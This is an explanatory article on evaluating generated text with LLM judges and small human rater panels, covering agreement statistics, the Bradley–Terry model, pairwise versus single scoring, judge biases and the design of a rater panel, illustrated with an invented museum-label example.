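# Evaluating generative outputs with LLM judges and small human panels when no standard metric exists

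## How can generated outputs be evaluated when there is no standard metric?

Evaluating a generative system means measuring how good its outputs are. The system is often a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text in reply to an instruction called a prompt. Some tasks have a standard metric, a fixed rule that gives the same output the same score no matter who applies it. Stories, reports, designs and advice have no such rule, so evaluators ask an LLM to judge the outputs, ask a few people to choose between them, or do both.

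### What a standard metric does

The simplest standard metric is an answer key. A multiple-choice question has one correct letter, and a script counts the matches. Computer programs need a looser test because programmers can write the same function in many ways. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems, and ran unit tests on each generated program instead of comparing it with a reference solution. Unit tests check that given inputs produce the right results, so a working program passes however it is written.

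A translation can't be checked against an answer key or by running it. Papineni (2002) acknowledged that a translation has "no single gold standard" and described a metric, BLEU, that measures closeness to professional translations instead. BLEU counts the words and runs of words that a machine translation shares with them. Single-word matches are used to measure adequacy and longer runs to measure fluency, and a penalty lowers the score of a translation that is too short. Papineni reported that BLEU scores correlated highly with human judgements of quality.

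All these metrics depend on good outputs sharing something a script can check: the same letter, the same behaviour, or mostly the same words. Good open-ended writing has no such common feature. Suppose a museum's reference label for a Greek bowl begins "This bowl held wine at an Athenian wedding." A generated label might begin "Guests at a marriage in Athens drank from this." They share two words and no run of two words, so an overlap metric scores the generated label near zero. "This bowl held oil at an Athenian wedding" scores well because it shares seven of its eight words with the reference, although it gets the bowl's contents wrong.

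Unit tests can fail in the same way, even on code. In 2026 OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of the 27.6% of problems in a well-known software repair benchmark that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole benchmark may be much lower, since the audit covered only problems that models often failed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a similar example from a simulated airline desk. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, and the test marked it as a failure.

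Anthropic also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that two experts working separately should reach the same pass-or-fail verdict on a well-specified task. But two curators could easily disagree about which of two accurate labels is better without either being wrong.

### An invented example: two systems that write museum labels

In this invented example, a museum wants a program to write labels for its collection and has two candidates, system A and system B. Each prompt contains one object's catalogue record and a request for a label of about 80 words. Both systems answer every prompt, so the museum has two labels for each object.

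Five raters each read the pairs of labels for 30 objects and choose the better label in each pair, with no ties allowed, which gives 150 votes. An LLM judge compares the two systems on the same 30 objects and on thousands more. The 30 shared pairs form a *calibration set*, the only pairs on which the museum can compare the judge's verdicts with the raters'.

### What a judge and a panel receive and return

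An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to score an output or choose the best of several. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, follow an earlier survey in describing what the judge receives and returns. It receives one or more outputs, the criteria, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a result, such as a score, label or ranking, sometimes with an explanation or suggestions for improvement.

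In *pointwise* evaluation the judge sees one output at a time and gives it a score of its own, say from 1 to 10. In *pairwise* evaluation it sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. (Listwise evaluation, in which it ranks several at once, is a third option.) A pairwise prompt for the museum could be as short as this:

> Below are a museum's catalogue record and two labels for the object. Choose the label that would better help an adult visitor with no special knowledge to understand the object. Do not reward a label for its length or its position. If a label contradicts the record, count that heavily against it. Explain your choice in one sentence, then write "1" or "2" on a line of its own.
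>
> Record: {catalogue record}
>
> Label 1: {first label}
>
> Label 2: {second label}

A script fills in the three slots, sends the text to the model, and reads the digit on the last line. It can do this thousands of times in an afternoon. The model may not follow the instruction about length and position. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the research institute RAND, lists the known weaknesses of LLM judges, including sensitivity to the wording of the prompt, a bias toward long answers, and a preference for the judge's own writing.

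A *human panel* is a small group of people, usually three to ten, whose choices serve as the reference. Each member, or *rater*, sees the record, two labels without the systems' names, and a question, then makes one choice per pair. Anthropic calls human grading the gold standard but lists its drawbacks as cost, slowness and the need for experts. It also notes that model graders need to be calibrated against people. For most teams, this means using a few human choices to calibrate a large number of automatic ones.

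### Where the two methods come from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to use pairwise comparisons to build a scale for qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer compares each pair many times and must choose one each time. The observer's answers about a pair will not always agree, and Thurstone used that inconsistency to measure how far apart the two specimens are. They lie far apart on the scale if one wins nearly every comparison, and close together if each wins about half the time.

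In the simplest version of the law, the distance between two specimens is 1.41 times x, where x is the point on a standard normal curve with the winning share (the share of comparisons the preferred specimen wins) below it. The unit is the spread of the observer's impressions of a single specimen. A 60% share gives x = 0.25 and a distance of about 0.36, while an 84% share gives x = 1 and a distance of about 1.4. The Bradley–Terry model, now the usual choice, serves the same purpose but uses a slightly different curve. Thurstone was more cautious about groups, because pooling several people's choices requires assuming that their impressions of a specimen form a single normal distribution. This assumption fails if the group splits into camps that like different things.

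LLM judging became systematic in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared chatbots on open-ended questions, where overlap metrics such as BLEU were of no use. The researchers wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six models. 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, also judged the pairs. The researchers also used Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply, and gathered around 30,000 votes in a month.

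The headline result was that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. On the first part of the MT-bench questions, leaving out ties, GPT-4 matched a human vote in 85% of cases, while two humans matched each other in 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched and close to 100% when one was much better. The six models ranged from GPT-4 itself down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, and a different mix would have changed the overall agreement rate.

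These figures are dated, since the judges of 2023 are several generations old. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* that reliability varies substantially with the dataset, the property being evaluated, the judge model and the kind of human annotation.

### Reliability and validity

A verdict is a measurement, whether a person or a model gives it. *Reliability* is how consistently repeated measurements give the same result. *Validity* is how well a measurement captures the quality the evaluator wants to measure. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error reduces reliability and systematic error reduces validity.

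Validity takes more work to establish, because someone first has to define the quality. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of guiding questions for users of LLM judges, borrows a four-step scheme from political science. The first step is a loose background concept, here "a good label". The second is a definite version of it, such as "an adult visitor with no special knowledge understands the object". The third is an indicator, which is the judge and its prompt or the raters and their question, and the fourth is the scores. The measurement is valid if one can read the scores as statements about the definite version.

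Reliable ratings are not necessarily valid. If one of the museum's raters always picks the left-hand label, this rater will give the same answer every time the same screen appears. The rater is perfectly reliable, but the answers don't depend on the labels' quality. A will win half of this rater's comparisons if the museum puts it on the left for half of the objects, and all of them if it is always on the left, however good or bad its labels are.

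### Measuring agreement: κ and α

Evaluators usually check reliability by asking whether raters agree with one another. Raw agreement flatters them, since two people who toss coins between A and B will agree half the time. *Cohen's kappa* (κ) corrects for this when there are two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of pairs and each chooses A half the time. By chance, they would both choose A on 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so chance agreement is 0.50 and κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If both raters instead choose A 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the same 85% agreement gives a κ of only about 0.17. The labels often attached to κ, such as "substantial" for values from 0.61 to 0.80,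 are based on the opinion of the two statisticians who proposed them.

*Krippendorff's alpha* (α) does a similar job for any number of raters, and it tolerates missing votes. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

When the five raters split four to one on a pair of museum labels, four of the ten possible pairs of raters disagree. If the panel split this way on every object, with A and B equally popular overall, observed disagreement would be 0.40 against an expected 0.50, and α would be only about 0.20. Social scientists customarily rely on data with α of at least 0.80 and draw only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.80. A panel can therefore produce a clear majority every time and still score poorly by this standard, because α measures how interchangeable the individual raters are, not how far their majority can be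 trusted.

Neither coefficient can detect a bias that the raters share. If two raters always pick the left side and see the same screens, with system A on the left half the time, they choose the same system for every object, so κ = (1.00 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 1. If the layout is shuffled separately for each rater, κ falls to about 0.

LLM judges do agree with each other for reasons that human raters don't share. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three people and three LLM judges score legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The LLM judges agreed with each other (α = 0.41) far more than the people did. But even GPT-5.5, the judge closest to the human scores, had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with their average. Part of that gap may be noise, since an average of three people who use the scale differently is unreliable.

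*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested LLM judges without relying on overall human scores. It made small edits to texts in four domains and checked whether the judges ignored changes in style and reacted to changes in meaning that human annotators had confirmed, as a valid judge should. With seven judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, the score for ignoring style edits was 0.945, but the score for reacting to meaning edits was only 0.319. The judges tended to notice when a claim had become broader but miss when it had become more strongly worded. In a museum's texts, for example, they might miss a change from "may have held wine" to "held wine".

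Researchers usually validate an LLM judge by comparing its ratings with human ratings, which assumes that the people measured the right thing. High agreement among the people does not prove that they did. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine annotators rated 300 responses with an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Noise in the human ratings can therefore hardly explain a large gap between the people and the judge in that study, but all nine annotators could have misread the instructions in the same way.

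Chehbouni and colleagues found inconsistent instructions in work on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings often used to validate LLM judges. The original annotators saw five summaries together and rated their fluency from 1 to 5, using a written definition. Of three later papers that tested LLM judges against these ratings, one gave the judge no definition of fluency, one wrote its own, and one kept the original but confused a lack of fluency with "disfluency", a speech disorder. One paper used a scale from 1 to 3, and another used a scale that went up to 100. A correlation between the human and LLM scores is hard to interpret because the people and the model were given different instructions.

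Average agreement can also hide where human and model ratings differ. Cong and colleagues ran 17 fairly small open models on SummEval and identified which ratings stayed erratic after accounting for each summary's quality and each rater's strictness. Human and model ratings of quality correlated moderately (0.37), but the cases that were hard for people were mostly not the ones that were hard for models (a correlation of 0.145). Models had particular trouble rating consistency, or whether a summary stays true to its source. The museum's judge could likewise match the panel on most labels and still be weakest at catching a label that contradicts the catalogue record.

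## Should outputs be scored singly or compared in pairs?

A pointwise score for a museum label depends on both the label and the rater's strictness. Suppose a lenient rater gives A's label 8 out of 10 and B's label 7, while a strict rater gives them 5 and 4. Their scores differ by three points, but both raters would choose A's label if asked to compare the two. If the museum had sent A's label only to the strict rater and B's only to the lenient one, B would have won 7 to 5.

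A pairwise choice shows only which output a rater prefers. If both raters prefer A's label, the museum still doesn't know whether the label is good enough to hang on a wall, or whether it is slightly or much better than B's.

### Strictness and the grading scale

LLM judges can be much stricter than people while ordering the work in a similar way. In November 2026 Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, had seven LLMs mark 56 student projects that human teaching assistants had already marked out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 gave marks 41.2 points lower on average, but its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' (0.74). GPT-6 Luna was 40.9 points lower, with a correlation of 0.70. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 6.3 points lower, but its correlation was just 0.46. Anyone who picked the grader with the smallest average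 difference would have picked the one that ordered the projects least like the assistants. (The correlations don't settle who was right about the level. The assistants may have been generous.)

Subtracting a fixed number from each grader's marks would not solve this, because the graders disagreed about how low to mark poor work. Alexander also had all seven models grade the same projects written by LLMs. The gap between the harshest and the most generous grader's average was 10 percentage points for one writer's projects and 54 for another's. When a single grader marked the same project three times, its highest and lowest marks differed by only about 6 points on average.

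The numbers on the scale matter too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked twelve graduate students and six LLMs to score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, with fractions allowed. On tasks with fairly objective criteria, the LLMs' scores were roughly proportional across scales, so a 4 out of 5 became about an 8 out of 10. On chatbot answers and news summaries, their scores shifted from one scale to another. With all the tasks pooled, absolute agreement between people and LLMs was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10, though the best scale varied by task. The judges also included older models such as GPT-4o, so 0–5 is a reasonable default rather than a rule. It is safer to give people and LLMs the same scale and to avoid comparing scores from different scales.

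### The Bradley–Terry model

With two systems, a win rate is enough. With three or more, the *Bradley–Terry model* turns the wins and losses into one strength, β, for each system. The probability that system i beats system j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(βᵢ − βⱼ)))

Equal strengths give a 50% win rate, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, a win rate of p corresponds to a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)).

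Suppose the museum adds a third system, C, and collects 100 votes on each pairing. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 70 times. The first result implies a gap in strength of 0.41 between A and B, and the second a gap of 0.85 between B and C. These add up to a gap of 1.25 between A and C, so A should beat C 78% of the time. A actually won 70%, so no set of strengths can match all three results exactly.

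The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the strengths that make the observed votes most probable. With these strengths, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 130 for A, 110 for B and 60 for C. Setting C's strength to 0 gives 0.71 for B and 0.99 for A. The fitted win rates are 57% for A over B, 67% for B over C and 73% for A over C. Leaderboards often multiply such strengths by about 174 to put them on the Elo scale used in chess, where A would lead B by 49 points.

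C's strength of 0 is an arbitrary starting point. Adding 5 to all three strengths would leave every prediction the same, because the formula uses only the differences between them. The strengths therefore rank the three systems but don't show whether any of them is good.

The basic formula does not account for ties. Suppose A wins 40 comparisons, B wins 20, and raters call the other 40 ties. Counting each tie as half a win for both gives A a 60% win rate and a gap of 0.41. Dropping the ties gives 67% and a gap of 0.69. Because this choice can make A's lead look much larger, a report should state which rule was used. Extended versions of the model give ties their own probability, which is highest when two systems are equally strong.

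The comparisons must also connect all the systems. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D, the votes can't show which pair is better. Adding 10 to the strengths of both C and D wouldn't change any prediction about the comparisons the raters made. Comparing B with C would link the pairs, but every conclusion about A versus D would then depend on that one link.

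A chain of comparisons is still not enough to estimate every system's strength if one system wins or loses all of its comparisons. If C never wins, lowering its estimated strength always makes the observed votes slightly more probable, so the best estimate is minus infinity. This can easily happen with a small panel. A common remedy is to add half a fictitious win for each system to every pairing, which keeps the estimates finite and pulls them slightly closer together.

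The same requirement limits what the museum can rank. Raters only compare labels for the same object, so no comparison links a label for a bowl to a label for a coin. The model can rank the systems, because raters compare their labels for every object, but it can't rank individual labels across the collection.

### When choices go round in a circle

Bradley–Terry strengths are single numbers, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Real choices are sometimes *non-transitive*, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

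Pairwise preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks the systems A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A single judge can produce a similar cycle by giving the most weight to accuracy in one comparison and to liveliness in another.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such circles in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each system's answers with those of one fixed baseline system. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, choices among three systems were non-transitive on 4.0% of the instructions when the systems clearly differed in quality and on 8.5% when they were close. For the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the share was 21–23% regardless of how much the systems differed,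 largely because that judge often chose by position. GPT-4-Turbo produced some circles even where all its verdicts stayed the same after the two answers were swapped, so position was not the only cause.

These judges date from 2023, and the gap between them suggests that better judges less often prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. But today's evaluations often compare systems of similar quality, where GPT-4-Turbo had the most trouble.

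Circular results matter most when everything is compared with a single baseline, because the museum's choice of baseline can then decide the winner. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With A as the baseline, C scores 60% and B scores 40%, so C comes first. With B as the baseline, A comes first, and with C as the baseline, B comes first.

Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this among 20 real systems. After they averaged over all the instructions and both presentation orders, there were no cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the win rates still didn't fit a single scale. They ranked the systems 20 times, using a different system as the baseline each time, and only 20% of the systems held the same place in every ranking.

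Their remedy was a *round-robin* design, which compares every system with every other and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This removes the dependence on one baseline. In the example above, each system wins half of its comparisons overall, and the model gives all three the same strength. With a correction for answer length, the round-robin ranking had a rank correlation of 96.4% with the public votes in Chatbot Arena, compared with 95.0% for the single-baseline method. This small gain requires many more comparisons, since 20 systems make 190 pairings instead of 19. The researchers also proposed matching each new system only with opponents near its level, which takes about five pairings for a leaderboard of 20 and worked almost as well.

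A round robin doesn't remove the circle, and the result still depends on which systems are included. In the example, if the museum added a near-copy of B, A would move into first place because it would have two opponents it usually beats. When there are only a few systems, the table of pairwise win rates is worth printing next to the strengths so that readers can see any circles.

### Why more prompts may not help a single scoring judge

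*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on the two formats, analysing about 350,000 LLM judgements. Anand took 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) and had nine LLM judges each score the systems' answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from the benchmarks MT-bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, and from a set that Anand had screened for prompts on which systems' scores differ widely.

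Scores vary for many reasons, and Anand split the variance into parts. These are the ones that matter for comparing systems:

- σ²ₛ is the real spread between the systems' average scores.
- σ²ₛᵢ reflects that some systems do better on some prompts ("items").
- σ²ₛⱼ reflects that some judges have a particular liking for some systems.
- σ²ₛᵢⱼ reflects a judge's liking for a system's answer to a particular prompt.
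- σ²ₑ is the change when the same judge scores the same answer again.

With nᵢ prompts, nⱼ judges and nᵣ runs, the error variance and the reliability are

error = σ²ₛᵢ/nᵢ + σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ + σ²ₛᵢⱼ/(nᵢnⱼ) + σ²ₑ/(nᵢnⱼnᵣ)

reliability = σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + error)

A judge's general strictness does not appear here because every system faces the same judges. A judge who takes 40 points off every system changes no comparison. The harmful term is σ²ₛⱼ, which captures a judge's preference for a particular system. If a judge prefers A's brisk style, that preference will persist however many labels the judge gives.

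Adding prompts shrinks every error term in the formula except σ²ₛⱼ/nⱼ, so with one judge, reliability can't rise above σ²ₛ / (σ²ₛ + σ²ₛⱼ) however many prompts are used. Anand calls this limit the ceiling and measured it twice, once with all nine judges and once with six. The six exclude a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of another judge reached through a different provider, so they are closer to what someone would choose today.

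| Prompt set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed, nine-judge set | Judges needed, six-judge set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Anand's screened prompts | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns show how many judges are needed to reach a conventional reliability threshold of 0.8 with 30 prompts and three runs. A single current judge can pass that threshold on three of the four sets.

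MT-bench needs 25 judges with 30 prompts, though by the formula three would be enough if prompts were unlimited. A reliability of 0.8 allows error variance of up to a quarter of σ²ₛ, or 0.011 on MT-bench. With 30 prompts, the σ²ₛᵢ term alone accounts for 0.0095 of that, which leaves little for error from the judges. Anand's advice to add judges before prompts therefore applies only once there is a reasonable number of prompts. On MT-bench, the best split was 30 prompts and four judges for a budget of 120 calls, and 108 prompts and ten judges for 1,080 calls. These counts assume that judges' errors are independent, but judges often make the same errors.

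The ceiling also applies specifically to the question of whether other judges from the same set would rank the systems in the same order. A museum that only wanted to know which system one particular judge prefers could measure that as precisely as it liked by adding prompts. But it wants to know which labels are better, and one judge's taste is a poor measure of that.

The judge's instructions made a large difference. Anand's main experiment used one general rubric. On matched MT-bench material, replacing it with the benchmark's own prompt, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Because all three changed together, this isn't evidence that a 1–10 scale is better than a 0–5 scale.

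Anand then compared these error levels with published claims. With one judge and 30 prompts, two systems' MT-bench scores must differ by at least 0.63 points on the 0–5 scale for the difference to be distinguishable from noise, or 0.56 with the benchmark's own instructions. Anand found 17 published MT-bench improvements, with a median of 0.17 points. All 17 were too small to detect with a single judge, even using the benchmark's full 80 prompts, though some may well be real.

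### What changed when the judges chose between pairs

In the pairwise test, four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 prompts. They saw each pair in both orders, twice. After removing incomplete data, Anand had 11 systems and 19 prompts. The ceiling for one judge was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Without the oldest systems, the ceiling was between 0.954 and 0.974, depending on the order.

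Anand attributes the low ceiling to rubric scoring rather than to LLM judging in general. The evidence that pairwise comparison does better is convincing, but the size of its advantage is less certain. Anand says the lower ends of the pairwise intervals, 0.934 and 0.824, are above every ceiling for single scores, which the paper gives as 0.600 to 0.798. That range omits the higher ceilings in the six-judge column, where three of the four are above 0.824. The pairwise test also used fewer judges, systems and prompts, so the format was not the only difference.

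Small differences between systems can still be hard to detect when the ceiling is high. Reliability measures error relative to the spread between systems, and these systems were very far apart, with win rates against the baseline from 10% to 87%. The error was still large in percentage points. To tell two systems apart, one judge needed their win rates to differ by 19.1 points with 30 prompts and 9.8 points with 805.

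Anand attributes this to the noise in a yes-or-no outcome over a few hundred prompts. But entering Anand's figure for σ²ₛⱼ (0.0011) into the formula gives a minimum detectable difference of about 9.2 points with one judge, even with unlimited prompts. If that estimate is right, a single judge's taste still limits what can be detected when the systems are close, as the museum's two candidates may be. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, and 70% of the improvements were too small to detect with one judge, compared with 51% with two.

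Comparing outputs in pairs also introduces an order effect that single scores don't have. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. An evaluation that always puts the new system first could therefore show an improvement as large as those typically published even if the new system is no better. The basic precaution is to show each pair in both orders.

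### What published papers leave out

Anand also checked how many papers give readers enough information to judge such results. Anand sampled 320 of the 628 papers found with fixed search queries, and an LLM successfully coded 312 of them. Of these, 227 compared systems with an LLM judge. Most of the 227 named the judge (91.2%) and gave the number of prompts (70.0%), but only 45.8% reported any uncertainty, 19.8% stated whether they had run the evaluation more than once, and 15.9% controlled the order of presentation. The last figure understates how often papers controlled order where it applied, because some used single scores and had no order to control. A person who coded 30 of the papers without seeing the LLM's answers agreed with it well overall (κ = 0.73) and very well on the question about repeated runs (κ = 0.89).

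Anand's study has other limits. The main judges came from only two companies, and the Arena-Hard results rest on 17 prompts. Treating the three configurations of each model as one system lowered MT-bench's nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404, so models are harder to tell apart than the headline figures suggest.

Reliable scores aren't necessarily valid, as Anand showed with the SummEval news summaries. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but the rank correlation with three human experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

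### Do people agree more when they compare?

The evidence from human raters also favours pairs, with some caveats. In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, Henkel and Hills (2023) had about 40 online workers assess short answers to reading questions. One group judged whether each answer was correct, and the other chose the more correct of two answers. Krippendorff's α was 0.66 for single answers and 0.80 for pairs, and accuracy rose from 73% to 86%. In a second task, about 250 workers assessed how expressively students read aloud, and α rose from 0.70 to 0.78 with pairs.

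Part of this gain comes from the study's design. Each pair contained one right and one wrong short answer, so a worker who was sure about either one knew the verdict on both. Under Thurstone's model, a worker who is right 73% of the time on single answers should be right about 81% of the time on such pairs, with no improvement in judgment. Workers were right on 86% of pairs, which leaves about 5 points of the 13-point gain for comparison itself. Judges comparing two good museum labels wouldn't have this advantage, because neither label is wrong. Workers judging single answers also chose between only two categories, so the study doesn't test pairs against a 1–10 scale.

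In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated ten image captions from 1 to 5, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.654 with one another. When they chose which of two captions fitted its image better, their average agreement (κ) was 0.85. But many of those pairs were easy, with an average difference of 2.57 points in earlier ratings. When both captions described the same image and the average difference was 1.16 points, κ fell to 0.78. Correlation and κ are not directly comparable, so we can't tell from these figures how much the format helped. Pairs saved little time, taking about 9.5 seconds per question against 10.2 for single ratings.

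Comparison may help more for some qualities than for others. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) examined whether replies to people with personal problems took the right approach, such as comforting or challenging the person. When two LLM judges scored each reply's approach separately, their preferences among replies to the same problem correlated at only 0.36. When they compared each reply directly with a human-written one, the correlation was 0.71. The researchers calculated that reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about seven separate scores per reply, or fewer than two comparisons.

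Separate scores did much better for the general quality of the advice, with a correlation between the two judges of 0.59 among replies from one model and 0.78 between models. This suggests that single scores can be reliable, but Kumar and colleagues give no matching figure for pairwise judgements of quality, so it doesn't show that single scores work better than pairwise comparisons there. One possible explanation for the difference is that judges share a rough sense of what good advice looks like but have no shared zero point for how challenging a reply is.

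### Which format suits which question

Comparing outputs in pairs works well for choosing between a few candidates, especially when there are few raters and they have had little training. It suits the museum's main question, which is whether A or B writes better labels. The raters don't have to agree on what a score of 7 means, and the museum can show the LLM judge each pair in both orders.

Scores suit questions about a fixed standard, such as whether a label is fit to print. They also take less work when there are many systems, because judges can score a new system without comparing it with the others. If the museum wants to compare this year's scores with last year's, it has to keep the same judge model, prompt and scale, since a new judge model may be 40 points stricter. If it uses scores to choose between systems, every judge should score every system.

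A single overall score is a poor way to catch a serious fault. Alexander took one finished project and planted a different error in each of seven copies. A false headline result lowered the average mark only from 95% to 92%. Invented data lowered it to 14%, because the rubric explicitly gave such projects zero and six of the seven graders applied that rule. A pairwise choice can also miss a fault, since the better of two labels may still be wrong. The museum could therefore ask which label is better and, separately, whether each one contradicts the catalogue record.

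## How should a small human panel run and check its comparisons?

The museum's five raters will cast only 150 votes, so a mistake in the set-up can easily affect the result more than the difference between the two systems does. Later analysis can rarely correct such mistakes.

*Howzat?* (Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar panel in unusual detail, including the parts that didn't go as planned. The researchers tested whether language models could write good hints for beginners stuck on a Java program. For each of four pieces of unfinished student code, they collected 20 hints from language models (four models, five prompts each) and five from experienced teachers. Eight to ten other Java teachers per piece of code then each compared 31 pairs of hints, choosing the better one in each pair. GPT-4's hints ranked highest on average, ahead of those written by teachers.

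### Before anyone sees an output

The museum starts by writing down one question. "Which label is better?" lets one rater reward accuracy and another charm, so the total mixes two qualities. The question in the LLM judge's prompt, about helping an adult visitor with no special knowledge, specifies the reader and the label's purpose. Brown and colleagues asked their raters to imagine that a student aged 16 to 18, in the first year of programming, had asked for help, and to pick the best automatic hint. They chose not to give a detailed rubric. A rubric might have reduced disagreement, but it would also have built the researchers' own views about hints into the votes.

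Next, the museum draws its 30 objects at random from the catalogue, before either system has written a label. Someone who picks the objects after reading the labels may unintentionally favour the ones where A did well. Brown and colleagues drew student sessions at random from one day's records, then picked by hand the moments when a student seemed stuck. Picking the moments took some judgement, but it couldn't favour any hint writer because no hints for that code existed yet.

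The museum also fixes how each system produces its labels, for example one label per object, with the same settings and no retries. If a developer runs A five times and keeps the best label while B gets one attempt, the panel is partly judging the developer's taste. The rule should also cover any editing of the labels. Brown and colleagues gave all the hints the same formatting and removed stock openings such as "Certainly!". They left in hints that addressed the teacher instead of the student, because that was a real fault of the model and its prompt.

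### Choosing the raters

Raters need the expertise that the question calls for. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays, and presented evidence that judges should be teaching at the level they are judging. Thwaites, Jadoulle and Paquot (2025), in *Comparative judgment in L2 writing assessment*, had separate groups of crowd workers, volunteers from the linguistics community, and trained raters compare the same 25 essays by learners of English. The comments that judges left after each decision suggested that the groups' scales were not equally valid as assessments of the essays, so the choice of raters can change what a panel measures.

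Curators would spot factual errors in the museum's labels, but they know too much to tell whether a newcomer would follow the text. Brown and colleagues asked teachers rather than students to compare hints, because the judges first had to understand a stranger's broken code. They accept that students might have preferred other hints. The museum could have a curator check each label against the catalogue record and five visitors choose between the labels.

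### Hiding the source and shuffling the pairs

Raters shouldn't know which system wrote a label, since their opinion of the system could affect their vote. Removing the names may not be enough, because if system A ends every label with a question, raters will soon recognise its work. Four of the 35 teachers who answered Brown and colleagues' survey mentioned AI without being asked, and the researchers regretted not asking everyone whether they thought AI had written the hints.

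Raters can also be badly wrong about which text AI wrote. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, a 2025 experiment, participants saw pairs of texts and said which one a person had written. Those who got no feedback were least accurate when they felt most certain, scoring below the 50% expected by chance. A rater who votes against the text they think AI wrote may therefore be voting against a person's work. The museum can ask raters which texts they thought were AI-written, but only after the last vote, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for clues.

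A script then shuffles the order of the objects and the side each label appears on, separately for each rater. A is on the left for 15 of the 30 objects, so a rater's habit of choosing the left side can't favour it. Shuffling the objects spreads the effects of practice and tiredness across them. If everyone started with the same object, all its votes would come from beginners. Brown and colleagues' raters typically took about 75 seconds over their first decision and 50 over their second, then sped up gradually from about 40 to 20. A few practice pairs that don't count also help.

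People seem to have little order bias on average. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), human raters chose the second of two randomly ordered responses almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time. But the human average could be near 50% even if one rater favored the first response and another favored the second.

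To check for side bias, Brown and colleagues compared the spread in raters' shares of left-hand choices with what coin tosses would give. The difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06), and they concluded that there was no bias, though it is safer to conclude only that there was no strong bias. An unbiased rater making 31 decisions would normally choose the left side between 10 and 21 times, so this check only catches a strong preference for one side.

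### Ties, a pilot and a written plan

Raters can use a tie option to avoid hard decisions, but without one, a rater who sees no difference has to guess, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) note in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that forced choices seem to be common practice across disciplines. Forced choices suit the museum because it has to pick one system anyway. A tie option makes more sense when the question is whether people notice any difference.

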